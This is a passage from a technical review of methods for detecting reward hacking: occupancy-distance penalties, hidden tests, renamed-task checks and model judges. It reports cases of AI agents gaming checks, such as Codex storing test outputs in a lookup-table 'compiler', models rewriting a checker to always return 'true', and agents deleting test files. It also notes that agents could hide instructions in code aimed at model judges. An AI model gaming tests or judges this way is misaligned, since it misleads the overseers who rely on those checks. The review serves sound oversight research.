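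People could estimate r by rating a sample of the base policy's behaviour. They could reuse those ratings for every generated reward on the task, because the base policy doesn't change. Liu and colleagues instead treat r as a setting, with lower values giving a more cautious policy. In their abstract, they report better worst-case returns than the method of Laidlaw and colleagues in every environment they tried. In one variant, the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, so the worst-case reward is a readable list of weights. A tester could read that list and judge whether anyone would want that reward. If nobody would, the alarm is probably false.

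A small divergence limits the possible loss in true return, even when r is unknown. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, applied to the true reward, the new policy's true return differs from the base policy's by at most √D standard deviations. If D is 0.04, the loss is at most 0.2 standard deviations. When this detector does not flag a policy, the harm the policy does is therefore limited, but the result provides little information about the reward.

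### Good policies that depart

The usual objection to distance-based detection is that a better policy also departs from the trusted one. The bound is meant to account for this by allowing a larger divergence when the proxy gain g is larger, but a hack often has a large proxy gain too.

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested how often a penalty can separate the two. They used four small grid worlds with planted loopholes. In one of them, the agent should push a box upwards, but a cell at the bottom gives a false bonus of 5 points, and collecting it repeatedly moves the box down. For each world they trained three policies:

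- a safe policy, trained in a version without the loophole, which served as the reference;
- a hacking policy, trained on the faulty reward;
- an ideal policy, trained on the true reward.

In one experiment, each policy's score was its return on the faulty reward minus λ times its distance from the safe policy. The aim was to find a value of λ that ranked the ideal policy first.

Such a value may not exist. Suppose the safe policy earns 10 on the faulty reward, the ideal policy 14 and the hacking policy 30, and the ideal and hacking policies are at distances 2 and 3 from the safe one. The ideal policy beats the safe one only if λ is below 2, and beats the hacking policy only if λ is above 16, so no value works. If the hacking policy were at distance 20 instead, any λ between about 0.9 and 2 would work. The penalty succeeds only when the hacking policy is far enough from the safe one to offset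 its extra reward.

Opryshko and colleagues repeated the test with ten training runs per world, two distances between occupancy measures and two ways of adding randomness to the policies. A suitable λ existed in 42 of the 160 cases, or 26%. No suitable λ existed in any run of a world where flipping a switch makes worthless rocks appear ten times as valuable as diamonds. In another world, one existed in every run with one kind of randomness and in about half the runs with the other. The suitable value could also differ from run to run.

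These are toy problems, and the researchers were arguing for a rival method. They also chose hacks that yield very high reward. But a serious flaw in a generated reward function may yield just as much, and the test was lenient because it allowed a separate λ for each run, chosen using the ideal policy.

The method proposed by Opryshko and colleagues uses trusted data instead of a trusted policy. Before learning from a new observation, it simulates further training with and without that observation and compares the resulting policies by their estimated return. The estimate is learned from data without hacks, and the method rejects the observation if including it lowers the estimated return. In seven tasks, this performed nearly as well as training on the true reward. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails when the learned estimate already contains the flaw. For example,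 a boat that earns points for collecting boosts during a race would learn to value boosts from the start. Many errors in generated rewards are probably of this kind, because the faulty program also scores ordinary behaviour.

People can also judge whether a policy that differs from a trusted one is better or worse. The method in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* collects preferences between pairs of runs, one by the policy trained on the proxy and one by a reference policy. It uses these preferences to train a correction to the reward, which mostly lowers the reward for steps in the worse run. The reference policy can be mediocre, since the method uses it only for contrast. In the environments of Pan and colleagues, the method repaired the proxies with far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch, though a formula, not people, supplied the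 preferences in these experiments. The method does require human review, which automated testing is meant to avoid, but people only have to compare pairs of runs.

### Reconstructing the reward behind a departure

A distance is a single number and doesn't show what the new policy does differently. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to recover these differences from a language model's behaviour before and after training on a reward model, a network that scores answers as people would. They use a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour.

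It assumes that training made each answer more likely in proportion to the exponential of its reward. Up to a constant for each prompt, the reward is then proportional to

log(π_trained(answer) / π_baseline(answer)).

A separate network estimates the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the trained model and its probability under the baseline. The network is given five answers to the same prompt, one from the trained model and four from the baseline, and learns to give the trained model's answer the highest score. The average of this logarithm over the trained model's answers is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the models. The method therefore starts from the same information as a distance-based detector, but keeps a score for every answer instead of a single average.

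The next step uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that expresses the reconstructed reward's internal activations as a sum of a few features, so that each feature contributes a known amount to the reward score. In answers already labelled as hacks, Beigi and colleagues look for features whose contribution is at least two standard deviations above normal. The detector's score is the total contribution of these features.

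They tested the reconstruction with five known reward models and the language model Llama-2-7B. The rank correlation between the reconstructed and actual rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89, although they claim in the paper's introduction that it was at least 0.89 in every case. They also tested detection on three kinds of hack.

| Kind of hack | AUROC, reconstructed features | AUROC, proxy reward alone | AUROC, simple rule for the hack |
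|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive optimisation of an artificial proxy | 91% | 72% | 58% |
| Needlessly long answers | 88% | 68% | 79% |
| Refusal of harmless requests | 86% | 71% | 63% |

For long answers, the method found 22 suspicious features in four groups: wordy elaboration, repetition, unnecessary caveats and padding with lists. These findings are more useful than a distance to someone repairing a reward.

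Distance alone isn't enough to detect hacking, so this method also needs labelled hacks. Beigi and colleagues estimate that it takes roughly 100 to 500 of them, and concede that collecting them requires some idea of what hacking looks like in the domain. The AUROC figures therefore measure how well the method detects known kinds of hack, and don't measure how well it would find a new one.

Reconstructing the reward from the policy's behavior is also less useful when the reward is a program that the tester can read. The tester already has the whole reward, and reconstruction recovers only the parts that the policy has acted on.

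## Success checks held back from training

A tester without a trusted policy or labelled hacks can still check success with a second measure that is kept out of training. In the highway example, the warning sign would be that average speed rises while commutes get longer.

### The gap between two scores

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, set coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a parser for a data format to an operating-system kernel. The agent can run a set of visible tests as often as it likes, but it never sees a set of hidden ones. If a program c passes a share s_visible(c) of the visible tests and a share s_hidden(c) of the hidden tests, its gap is

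Δ(c) = s_visible(c) − s_hidden(c).

For a policy that gets one verdict per answer, the gap is the share of its answers that pass the proxy minus the share that pass the held-out check. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) made an early measurement of this kind for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They optimised against a learned reward model and scored the results with a stronger one.

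Reward programs like Eureka's return numbers in their own units, so a tester cannot meaningfully subtract a held-out measure in minutes of commuting from a proxy reward in metres per second. The tester can instead check whether the held-out measure gets worse while the proxy improves, which would mean the gap between them is growing.

A gap of zero can mean that the policy passes nothing. Jiang and colleagues give the pass rates on the visible tests and on all the tests for 20 training runs, ten of them with a penalty for detected shortcuts. Seven of the ten runs without a penalty had gaps of 88 to 98 points. Three of the 20 runs had collapsed and passed no tests, so their gap was zero. In another run, 8% of solutions passed the visible tests and none passed all the tests, so the gap was only 8 points even though every solution that earned the reward failed the full set of tests.

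*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) counts hacks only among solutions that pass the visible tests, because otherwise a model that failed every visible test would appear never to hack. For the same reason, the share of accepted answers that fail the held-out check is useful to report alongside the gap.

### Hacks, unfinished work and faulty checks

One SpecBench task was to write a C compiler. The agent Codex ran the visible test programs through the compiler already installed on the machine and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" only looked up each program in the table, so it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. This gap indicates hacking, because the table is useful only for passing the visible tests.

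On a database task, agents often wrote separate code for each type of command. Each piece passed its own visible test, but queries that combined several commands failed because the pieces didn't share information. One such database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues don't regard such failures as deliberate, and found them much more common than deliberate exploits. Like the unfinished programs in EvilGenie, these databases are still evidence against using the visible tests as a reward.

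The size of a gap can't distinguish hacking from ordinary overfitting or an ordinary bug. Among the runs with a penalty, Jiang and colleagues classify one with a 25-point gap as honest and one with a 33-point gap as hacking. The program itself is more informative. Overfitting or a bug has a cause that makes sense without the visible tests, such as a slow algorithm or a forgotten special case. A hack relies on something specific to those tests, such as their inputs or the file that contains them.

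Khalifa and colleagues built an environment in which a model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model can edit both the file that states the puzzle and the file that checks the answer. A separate calculation, which training never uses, checks the expression against the original numbers. A wrong expression can pass the editable check only if the model has changed one of the files, so every answer that passes that check but fails the separate one is a hack. After training, one model with 7 billion parameters hacked in 96% of its attempts, nearly always by making the check return "true" whatever the answer. A model with 3 billion parameters hacked in 61%, always by changing the target.

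A gap can also arise because the hidden tests reject correct work, in which case the policy and the reward may both be fine. SpecBench guards against tests that no correct program can pass by including a reference program for each task that passes both sets of tests. The hidden tests could still reject other correct programs.

### Hidden tests against model judges in EvilGenie

EvilGenie, the benchmark by Gabor and colleagues, compares three kinds of detector on the same programs. For each of its 154 hard contest problems, the researchers withheld a random 30% of the tests, up to ten, without telling the agents.

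- **Hidden tests:** this detector flags a program that passes every visible test and fails at least one hidden test.
- **File edits:** this detector flags any change to the test files, including deletion.
- **Model judges:** a language model reads the problem and the final program, but not the tests, and classifies the program as a hack, a heuristic or an honest attempt.

A heuristic here is a program that handles many cases without solving the general problem. A person reviewed all 27 flagged cases and spot-checked some of the others. Gabor and colleagues describe five judges in their method but report results for seven.

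The table covers the 308 programs written by Codex and Claude Code. The row for hidden tests comes from the researchers' breakdown of test results, with heuristics counted as false alarms. Gabor and colleagues report 12 hacks, but each judge's hits and misses add up to 11.

| Detector | Misses, sound problems (4 hacks) | False alarms, sound problems | Misses, faulty problems (7 hacks) | False alarms, faulty problems |
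|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Hidden tests | 2 | 6 | 3 | 0 |

GPT-5 found nine of the 11 hacks and raised three false alarms, while the hidden tests found six hacks and raised six false alarms. Gabor and colleagues conclude that hidden tests added very little to a good judge, but the miss rates are very uncertain because there were only 11 hacks.

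Of the five hacks that the hidden tests missed, three had failed some visible tests, so the rule didn't apply to them. The other two passed every hidden test, but their problems had faulty tests, and the hidden tests may well have had the same fault as the visible ones. Three heuristic programs written by Claude Code also passed every visible and hidden test on sound problems. One heuristic of this type solved small inputs by brute force and printed 0 for all large ones.

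Three of the six false alarms were other heuristics, which some testers would want to catch. The other three were honest programs, and Gemini CLI, the third agent, wrote a fourth. Each of these four failed exactly one hidden test. Requiring two failures before flagging a program would have cleared them all, but it would also clear some shortcuts that work on most inputs.

The file check raised no alarms for Codex or Claude Code. It raised six for Gemini CLI, but the submitted program was correct in all six cases. In five of them, the agent had deleted the test files after passing the tests.

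Hidden tests still have advantages over judges. They usually cost less, and an agent can't influence them by hiding instructions in its code. Gabor and colleagues suggest using them as a first filter in large studies, and note that judges have done worse on larger software projects than on contest problems.

### How many hidden tests a shortcut can pass

Suppose a shortcut passes each hidden test with probability 0.9, independently of the others. It then passes all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Reducing this to below 5% would take 29 tests, but more tests mean more false alarms. If an honest program has a 1% chance of failing each test, it has a 10% chance of failing at least one of ten and a 25% chance of failing at least one of 29.

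Choosing the hidden tests at random from the same pool as the visible ones makes them less useful for catching shortcuts, because a shortcut that has passed the visible tests is likely to pass the hidden ones too. Suppose a problem has 23 visible tests and 10 hidden ones. A shortcut that works on 90% of inputs passes all the visible tests only 9% of the time, so it seldom earns the reward. A shortcut that works on 99% of inputs passes them 79% of the time, and when it does, it has a 90% chance of passing the hidden tests as well.

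Hidden tests are more informative if their inputs differ in kind from those in the visible tests. A shortcut that passes only half of such hidden tests has about a one in a thousand chance of passing ten picked at random. In SpecBench, for example, the visible tests cover one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine features in ways that the task description already requires. Claude Code passed nearly all the visible tests under three search methods, but the average gap between its visible and hidden pass rates was 43 to 48 points.

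### The same answer on a renamed task

A held-out check can also test the same answer by a different method. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* does this for the train puzzles described earlier, where the ordinary verifier accepts a list of the eastbound trains instead of a rule.

The second check renames every train and car, so "train0" might become "t1", but leaves their colours and other properties unchanged. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list that mentions "train0" doesn't. The check also exposed disguised lists, such as a rule that a train goes east if it contains one of several cars identified by name. It needs only the final answer, so it also works for commercial models whose internal activations outsiders can't inspect.

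The benchmark has 1,000 tasks at four levels of difficulty. The pass rates below are for the hardest 250. The ordinary verifier's rates are calculated by adding the tasks the model passed with shortcuts to those it really solved.

| Model | Shortcuts in 1,000 tasks | Passes ordinary verifier, hardest tasks | Still passes after renaming, hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 83 | 68% | 44% |
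| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 | 30% | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 8% | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 | 77% | 3% |
| Olmo-3.1 32B | 13 | 5% | 2% |
| Olmo-3 32B | 0 | 2% | 2% |

By the ordinary verifier, GPT-5 nano would appear to be the best model on the hardest tasks, although it solved hardly any of them.

The researchers attribute the shortcuts to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because eight models without such training took none. This comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers had to guess how OpenAI trained its models, and two Olmo-3 models with such training also took no shortcuts. Better evidence comes from an experiment that trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps on the same tasks, one rewarded by the ordinary verifier and the other by the renamed check. The first copy's two scores separated at around step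 250 and were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10 by the end, while the gap stayed near zero for the other copy.

The near-zero gap shows that this copy didn't learn to list names, but it doesn't rule out other shortcuts, because the renamed check was no longer held out. Renaming also wouldn't catch a long rule that lists the eastbound trains by describing each one's colours and lengths, because such a rule doesn't depend on names.

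### A preregistered test with leaky verifiers

Zhang asked whether training on tests that accept wrong programs also makes a model worse on new tasks. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main design and the criteria for the result before seeing the data. Ten copies of the same small model were trained on the same tasks, five with rewards from the original tests and five with rewards from the extra tests in the larger suite. Both groups used the same random seeds. Zhang then scored all ten copies on 292 new tasks, using only extra tests.

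The copies trained on the original tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward during training than the other copies, but scored only 0.20 points lower on the new tasks. The 95% upper bound on that difference was 0.75 points, below the 1.5-point limit Zhang had set in advance. The gap on the training tasks therefore showed a flaw in the reward, but there was little evidence that it harmed the policy, at least for models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and short programs.

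Zhang also identified tasks with weak tests before any training on the reward. The untrained model wrote 16 programs for each task, and Zhang calculated what share of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This share predicted where wrong programs would later earn reward, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On the tasks that looked weak beforehand, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the remaining tasks. A tester with a sample of answers and a stricter check can apply the same method to a generated verifier.

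The stricter check can also be wrong. In the audit of accepted programs that failed the extra tests, Zhang's estimate of the share that were really wrong fell from 69% to 60% and then to 48%. It fell because closer study showed that more of the failures had other causes, such as invalid inputs, time limits and extra tests that rejected correct code. In two other model families, the share was 45% and 63%. Counting every failure as a wrong program would have roughly doubled the figure in the main experiment.

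The gap grew during training on the train puzzles, but the share of false passes in Zhang's experiment did not. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) suggests a reason. In its experiments, hacking increased when the same hack worked on more prompts, and this effect disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the model. A list of names works in every train puzzle, so each success makes the same hack more likely in the next puzzle. The errors in Zhang's data were more specific. Even in the largest lasting group of false passes, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different.

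The number of errors a held-out check uncovers is also a poor measure of how much harm those errors do. *Wrong the Same Way* compares verifier repairs that remove the same number of errors, and finds that the accuracy of the trained policies differs by up to 38 percentage points.

### An exact score for the stated reasons

A check can test how the policy justifies its answer as well as the answer itself. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) studies programs that allow or block an action based on ten features, such as the type of tool and the user's role. A language model must explain a decision by naming the features that caused it. There are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, so a computer can find every minimal sufficient reason, meaning a smallest set of features that fixes the decision whatever the values of the others.

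This makes it possible to score the reasons given in every response exactly, though not the model's internal reasoning. Precision is the share of named features that belong to some minimal reason, and recall is how much of a minimal reason the response covers. The exact score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, minus deductions for excessive length or a wrong decision.

One of the flawed rewards, the sufficiency reward, checks only whether the named features are enough to determine the decision. Suppose three features matter and the model names eight, including those three. The model receives the full sufficiency reward, but its precision is 3/8 and its recall is 1, so its exact score is about 0.55.

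Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on different rewards for 150 steps each and tracked the exact score throughout. The model began with an exact score of 0.731 on 96 test cases. Where the table gives two figures, they are for two random seeds.

| Reward used in training | Its own score late in training | Exact score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0.932, 0.887 | 0.838, 0.905 |
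| Sufficiency | 1.000, 0.988 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | 1.000 | 0.692 |
| Correct decision only | 1.000 | 0.714 |
| Exact score computed with one rule missing | 0.619, 0.458 | 0.875, 0.840 |

The model hacked the sufficiency reward by naming more and more features. Its explanations got worse while its reward scores were nearly perfect. On the test cases, the gap for one seed was 0.27.

The reward for correct decisions had a gap of about 0.29, but the gap had been there from the start and the model had learned no exploit. Nearly every response already contained the right decision, so 137 of the 150 training steps gave the model nothing to learn from and its exact score hardly changed. A tester who sees only the final gap can't tell whether the model learned an exploit, so it is worth measuring the held-out score before training as well.

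With one rule missing, the reward scored the model well below its exact score, yet training improved the explanations. The training algorithm depends mainly on how responses rank against each other, and the reward ranked them mostly correctly even though its scores were inaccurate.

The sufficiency reward did much less harm in a second implementation. The researchers define harm as the shortfall in exact score compared with training on the exact score. It was 0.218 in the original experiment and between 0.017 and 0.096 in ten further comparisons, seven of which were more than two standard errors above zero. They tested several explanations for the difference, but none accounted for it.

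Even a good check can fail on new inputs. When Arunkumar and colleagues tested the models on real access policies, the one trained on sufficiency still named nearly every feature, but it had the highest combined score of precision and recall. Naming every feature lowers precision only slightly when most features matter. The researchers could see the model's low precision only when they looked at precision and recall separately.

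### Keeping the check out of training

A check loses some of its value once training or selection uses it. Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set and kept the same hidden tests. The gap shrank from 35 to 9 points on the database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task. A smaller gap after such a change may be a real improvement, but the visible tests have also become more like the hidden ones, so the comparison is less independent.

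*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robot policies, recommends keeping some verifiers out of training, because a policy that has really improved should pass those too. It also warns that an error margin estimated from one set of recorded runs holds only while later runs come from the same distribution. Training a policy against a verifier changes the runs, so a check that worked well on early policies may need recalibration for later ones.

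Using a check to select among candidates can bias its scores even if no policy trains on it. In the compiler task, the search had earlier produced a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search chose the lookup table because it selected by visible score. Selecting by hidden score would have avoided that mistake, but the winner's hidden score would then overestimate its performance.

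The effect can be large when there are many candidates. Suppose Eureka's 400 reward programs led to 400 policies that each succeed half the time, and the tester gives every policy 20 held-out trials. If the results are independent, there is a 91% chance that at least one policy succeeds in 16 or more of its trials, an apparent success rate of at least 80%. In new trials, that policy would still succeed 50% of the time on average.

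## When a model writes or judges the success check

People designed the hidden tests, renamed puzzles and exact scores described in the previous section, just as they supplied the fitness function in Eureka. A pipeline that runs without people usually relies on a language model to measure success. The model either writes a program that measures success or judges the trained policy's behaviour directly.

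### The argument about shared errors

A common objection is that having a model write the check moves the flaw into the check instead of finding it. Suppose a city asks a model for a reward that keeps traffic moving at the highway merge, and the model writes average speed. The city then asks the same model for a measure of success on the same request. If the model took the request to be about speed, it may do so again and count the share of cars travelling above 25 metres per second. The policy that parks a car on the ramp does well on both measures, so their agreement is not evidence that people arrive.

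The argument holds only if the reward and the check tend to be wrong on the same tasks. A check that is often wrong still catches most flaws if its errors fall on different tasks than the reward's. As an invented example, suppose a model writes a reward and a check for each of 1,000 tasks and gets 20% of each wrong. Suppose also that training on a flawed reward always produces a policy that hacks it, and that a correct check flags every hack and passes every honest policy, while a wrong check does the reverse.

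| | Errors independent | Errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Reward flawed, check correct (flaw caught) | 160 | 20 |
| Reward flawed, check wrong (flaw missed) | 40 | 180 |
| Reward sound, check correct (correct pass) | 640 | 780 |
| Reward sound, check wrong (false alarm) | 160 | 20 |

Both checks are wrong equally often, but the independent check catches 80% of the flawed rewards and the other check catches 10%. The worse check looks better to someone who can't see the true reward, because it passes 96% of the policies, compared with 68% for the independent one.

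More generally, let e be the share of tasks on which the reward is wrong, and assume the check has the same error rate. Let ρ be the correlation between the two errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always occur together. The share of flawed rewards that the check catches is then

(1 − e)(1 − ρ).

In the shared case above, the correlation ρ is 0.875. If a better model halved both error rates and ρ stayed the same, the check would still catch only 11% of the flaws.

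Some errors are more likely than others to appear in both the reward function and the check. Of the three kinds of misspecification that Pan and colleagues planted, a wrong weight may be the least likely to recur, because a check that measures one outcome has no weights. A wrong quantity, such as speed instead of commute time, comes from how the model interprets the task, and the same interpretation can lead it to use that quantity in the check.

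Testing the premise requires tasks for which people already have a good measure of success. Two models would each write rewards and checks for these tasks, and the human measure would show which of the policies trained on those rewards hack. If each model's checks missed more of the hacks on its own rewards than on the other model's, the models would be repeating their reward errors in their checks. Repeating the test with a second description of each task, written by someone else, would show how many of the errors come from the task description. A tester could also plant a known bias in a judge, but that would show the effect of a shared error, not how often one occurs. None of the systems below has been tested this way, though some of their results are relevant to the premise.

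### Metrics written from the same description

*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) introduces LEARN-Opt, a system designed to remove Eureka's dependence on a human-provided fitness function. It takes a description of what the robot can sense and do, and a sentence stating the task, such as making a four-legged "ant" run forward as fast as possible.

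1. A language model reads both texts and writes eight reward programs, and a policy trains on each, as in Eureka.
2. The model reads the same texts again, reasons about what good behaviour would look like and proposes a metric.
3. It writes one program that computes the metric from recorded runs and another that ranks the policies by it.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until there are three such pairs of programs, called analyzers, which vote on the best reward.
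5. The search continues as in Eureka's loop, and the same three analyzers judge every later round.

In the main experiments, GPT-4.1 nano, a small model from OpenAI, wrote both the rewards and the metrics. Voting among the analyzers protects against random errors. If each analyzer independently chose wrongly between two rewards 20% of the time, a majority of three would choose wrongly about 10% of the time. Voting would not help if the errors came from the text the analyzers share. Cardenoso and Caarls found that using more than three analyzers did not significantly increase agreement with choices based on human metrics. Shared errors would produce such a plateau, but so would candidate rewards too similar in quality to rank reliably.

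The ant's description shows how the reward and the metric could share an error. It lists forward speed relative to the robot's own body, so if both used only that number, an ant running in a circle would score as well as one running straight ahead. Eureka's measure, distance gained, would distinguish them. The humanoid robot's description wrongly gives the number of observations as 36, the figure for the ant, although the quantities it lists add up to 75. It is unknown whether this mistake affected any reward or metric, but every program for that task started from the same text.

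To measure the effect of the generated metrics, Cardenoso and Caarls ran the same search with human metrics instead. They repeated each search ten times and scored the results with the human metrics. The figures below are averages over the ten searches, after retraining with four new random seeds.

| Task and human measure | Simulator's own reward | Search with generated metrics | Search with human metrics |
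|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart: squared angle error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.59 | 6.88 |
| Quadcopter: distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Ant: forward speed (higher is better) | 7.04 | 5.30 | 7.01 |
| Humanoid: forward speed (higher is better) | 5.79 | 4.46 | 4.53 |
| Robot arm: share of steps with the drawer open (higher is better) | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

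The generated metrics did considerably worse for the quadcopter and the ant, where results also varied much more between searches. They made little difference for the humanoid and the drawer, but the drawer is a weak test because the system description already includes the human metric's threshold of 0.35 for counting the drawer as open.

The paper's main claim, that LEARN-Opt performs at least as well as Eureka, relies largely on the best of the ten searches. For the ant, that search reached a speed of 8.07. But the researchers used the human metric to identify the best search, and a fully automatic pipeline wouldn't have that metric. Someone who ran LEARN-Opt once and accepted its choice should expect results closer to the averages in the table.

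One result suggests that using different models for the two roles may help. Cardenoso and Caarls also tested six models that each filled both roles, and a mixed version in which GPT-4.1 nano wrote the rewards and the larger GPT-4.1 mini wrote the metrics. Only the mixed version produced a reward that beat the simulator's own on the humanoid task. GPT-4.1 mini did not produce one when it filled both roles, so the size of the evaluating model does not explain the result by itself. But this was the best of several searches on a single task, and could easily be luck.

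These experiments compare ordinary policies, such as fast and slow ants, and don't identify any as hacks. A metric can rank a slow ant below a fast one and still give a high score to an ant that exploits the reward. Such an ant would score well on the generated metric and badly on the human one, so the data could be used to look for these cases, but the paper reports only how often the same candidate scored best on both metrics.

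### A model that chooses between racing agents

Some tasks are hard to reduce to a metric. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) wanted agents that win races in Gran Turismo 7 while following the rules and showing good sportsmanship. (This Ma is not the lead author of Eureka.) Their system uses a model, rather than a written metric, to judge the driving.

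In each of four rounds, GPT-4o writes ten reward functions and a filter keeps five. GPT-4.1 then compares every pair of the five trained agents, using video and frame-by-frame data such as speed and position. It reviews up to three minutes of driving in 15-second clips, describes both agents in each clip, and then names the better one. A standard statistical model turns the ten comparisons into a ranking. A person watches the winning agent and writes comments for the next round.

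The filter compares each new reward with the judge's earlier choices. A reward agrees with a choice if it gives the higher average to the stretch of driving the judge preferred. The score is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of comparisons, so a reward that agrees in eight cases out of ten scores 0.6. In a separate test, the score predicted the judge's later preferences comfortably better than chance only after about 100 comparisons. A full run collected 40, so Ma and colleagues doubt the filter helped much.

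With more data, the filter could make errors shared by the judge and the rewards more common. It discards rewards that disagree with the judge, so if the judge overrates some kind of driving, the remaining rewards will tend to overrate it too. The judge will then look more reliable because fewer trained agents contradict it.

To test the judge, ten people familiar with the game compared pairs of agents from ten of the rounds, without knowing the judge's choices. At least two people labelled each pair. Guessing would give 50% agreement.

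| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| People with one another | 78.5% |
| Model with people, given video and driving data | 74.1% |
| Model with people, given driving data only | 71.5% |
| Model with people, given video only | 63.0% |

With both inputs, the model agreed with people almost as often as they agreed with one another. Without the driving data, its agreement fell by 11 percentage points, although people had made their choices from video alone. A tester whose robot or simulator does not provide such detailed data can therefore expect agreement closer to 63% from a model of this generation.

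Agreement on pairs is weak evidence that the judge can detect a hack. The judge always has to name a winner, even if all five agents cheat. It also sees only the opening minutes of a race that can last half an hour. And it judges agents after 300 epochs of training, while the final agent trains from scratch for 1,500 and so has time to learn exploits that the judge never saw.

Another experiment comes closer to testing the whole pipeline without people. Ma and colleagues replaced the human comments with a model's description of the agent and kept the judge. They then disqualified any final agent that spent more time off the track, or in contact with other cars, than the worst of five agents trained on an expert-designed reward. All ten runs with human comments passed, compared with three of the ten without them. In every round of the seven failed runs, the judge had picked the agent it rated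 best. It may have picked rule-breaking agents over others, it may have had only rule-breaking agents to choose from, or the rule-breaking may have started during the longer final training.

Some agents in the study took illegal shortcuts, which is why the researchers measured time off the track. They don't report how often the judge preferred such an agent, so the rate at which it missed hacks is unknown. The judge also received the same statement of the goal as the model that wrote the rewards.

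The generated rewards provide some evidence about which errors recur. Ma and colleagues compared them all with the reward used to train their best agent. After they adjusted the weights of each reward's components to match that reward as closely as possible, the average correlation was close to 1. The model had therefore chosen nearly the same quantities each time, and the rewards differed mainly in their weights. If a quantity had been missing from one reward, it would probably have been missing from most of them. The rewards came from one model, and the result doesn't show that the model's checks would have the same gap, but it fits the suggestion that wrong quantities are more likely to be shared than wrong weights.

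### Full marks for failed robot tasks

Vision-language models, which take images or video as well as text, can also score a single attempt. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested 22 of them on 2,831 recordings of real robots. Each model received a command and a video and scored the result from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). The benchmark's main measure is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the model's score and the correct one. If all five correct scores were equally common, a model that always answered 3 would have an error of 1.2.

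The overall error is an average over 23 sets of recordings. One of these, RoboArena, contains 1,000 attempts by robot policies, with scores from human evaluators.

| Model | Overall error | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
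| Qwen2.5-VL 3B (last of 22) | 1.607 | 1.443 |

Lee and colleagues trained the two RoboReward models for this purpose. All the general models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

For a detector, the direction of errors matters more than their average size. A judge that is off by one point on 80% of attempts has a mean error of 0.8. So does a judge that scores 80% of attempts correctly but gives a 5 to the other 20%, which deserve a 1. The benchmark's main measure can't distinguish the two judges, although only the second passes complete failures.

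Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained for robotics, misjudged three recordings, scoring two too high and one too low. In one, the robot misses the handle and the drawer stays closed, but the model gives it 5 out of 5. In another, the robot opens the drawer but gets 2. In the third, the robot is told to put a toy monkey on a towel and gets 5, although its gripper is still holding the monkey above the towel. When the researchers asked the model to describe the first video, it reported a firm grasp and a pull, neither of which happened. It seems to have described how such a task usually goes.

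The benchmark's labels may contain a shared error. Most of the source recordings show successes, so Lee and colleagues created failures by cutting videos short or pairing them with different commands. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is labeled a failure if the command is to clean the pot. GPT-5 mini described the videos, planned the new commands and rejected labels it considered wrong. A person then confirmed each test label with GPT-5 mini's reasoning on the screen. GPT-5 mini ranks second overall, but only fifth on RoboArena, where people had assigned the scores. It may have benefited from a test it helped to write, but most models' errors vary widely from one set of recordings to another, so its drop in rank could have another cause.

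The researchers also used the models' scores as rewards for a real robot arm. The starting policy moved the monkey in 5% of trials and opened the drawer in 10%. Training on a person's verdicts raised these rates to 75% and 90%, and training on RoboReward 8B's scores raised them to 50% and 80%. With Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 as the judge, they reached only 10% and 45%. Each figure comes from 20 trials. A judge that rewards failures or overlooks successes could cause such poor results, and Lee and colleagues don't report which error was responsible.

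The benchmark contains ordinary failures: successful attempts that were cut short, competent work on a different task, and attempts in which a policy failed at the task. It has no set of attempts by policies that had learned to exploit a reward.

### Why ordinary failures are an easier test

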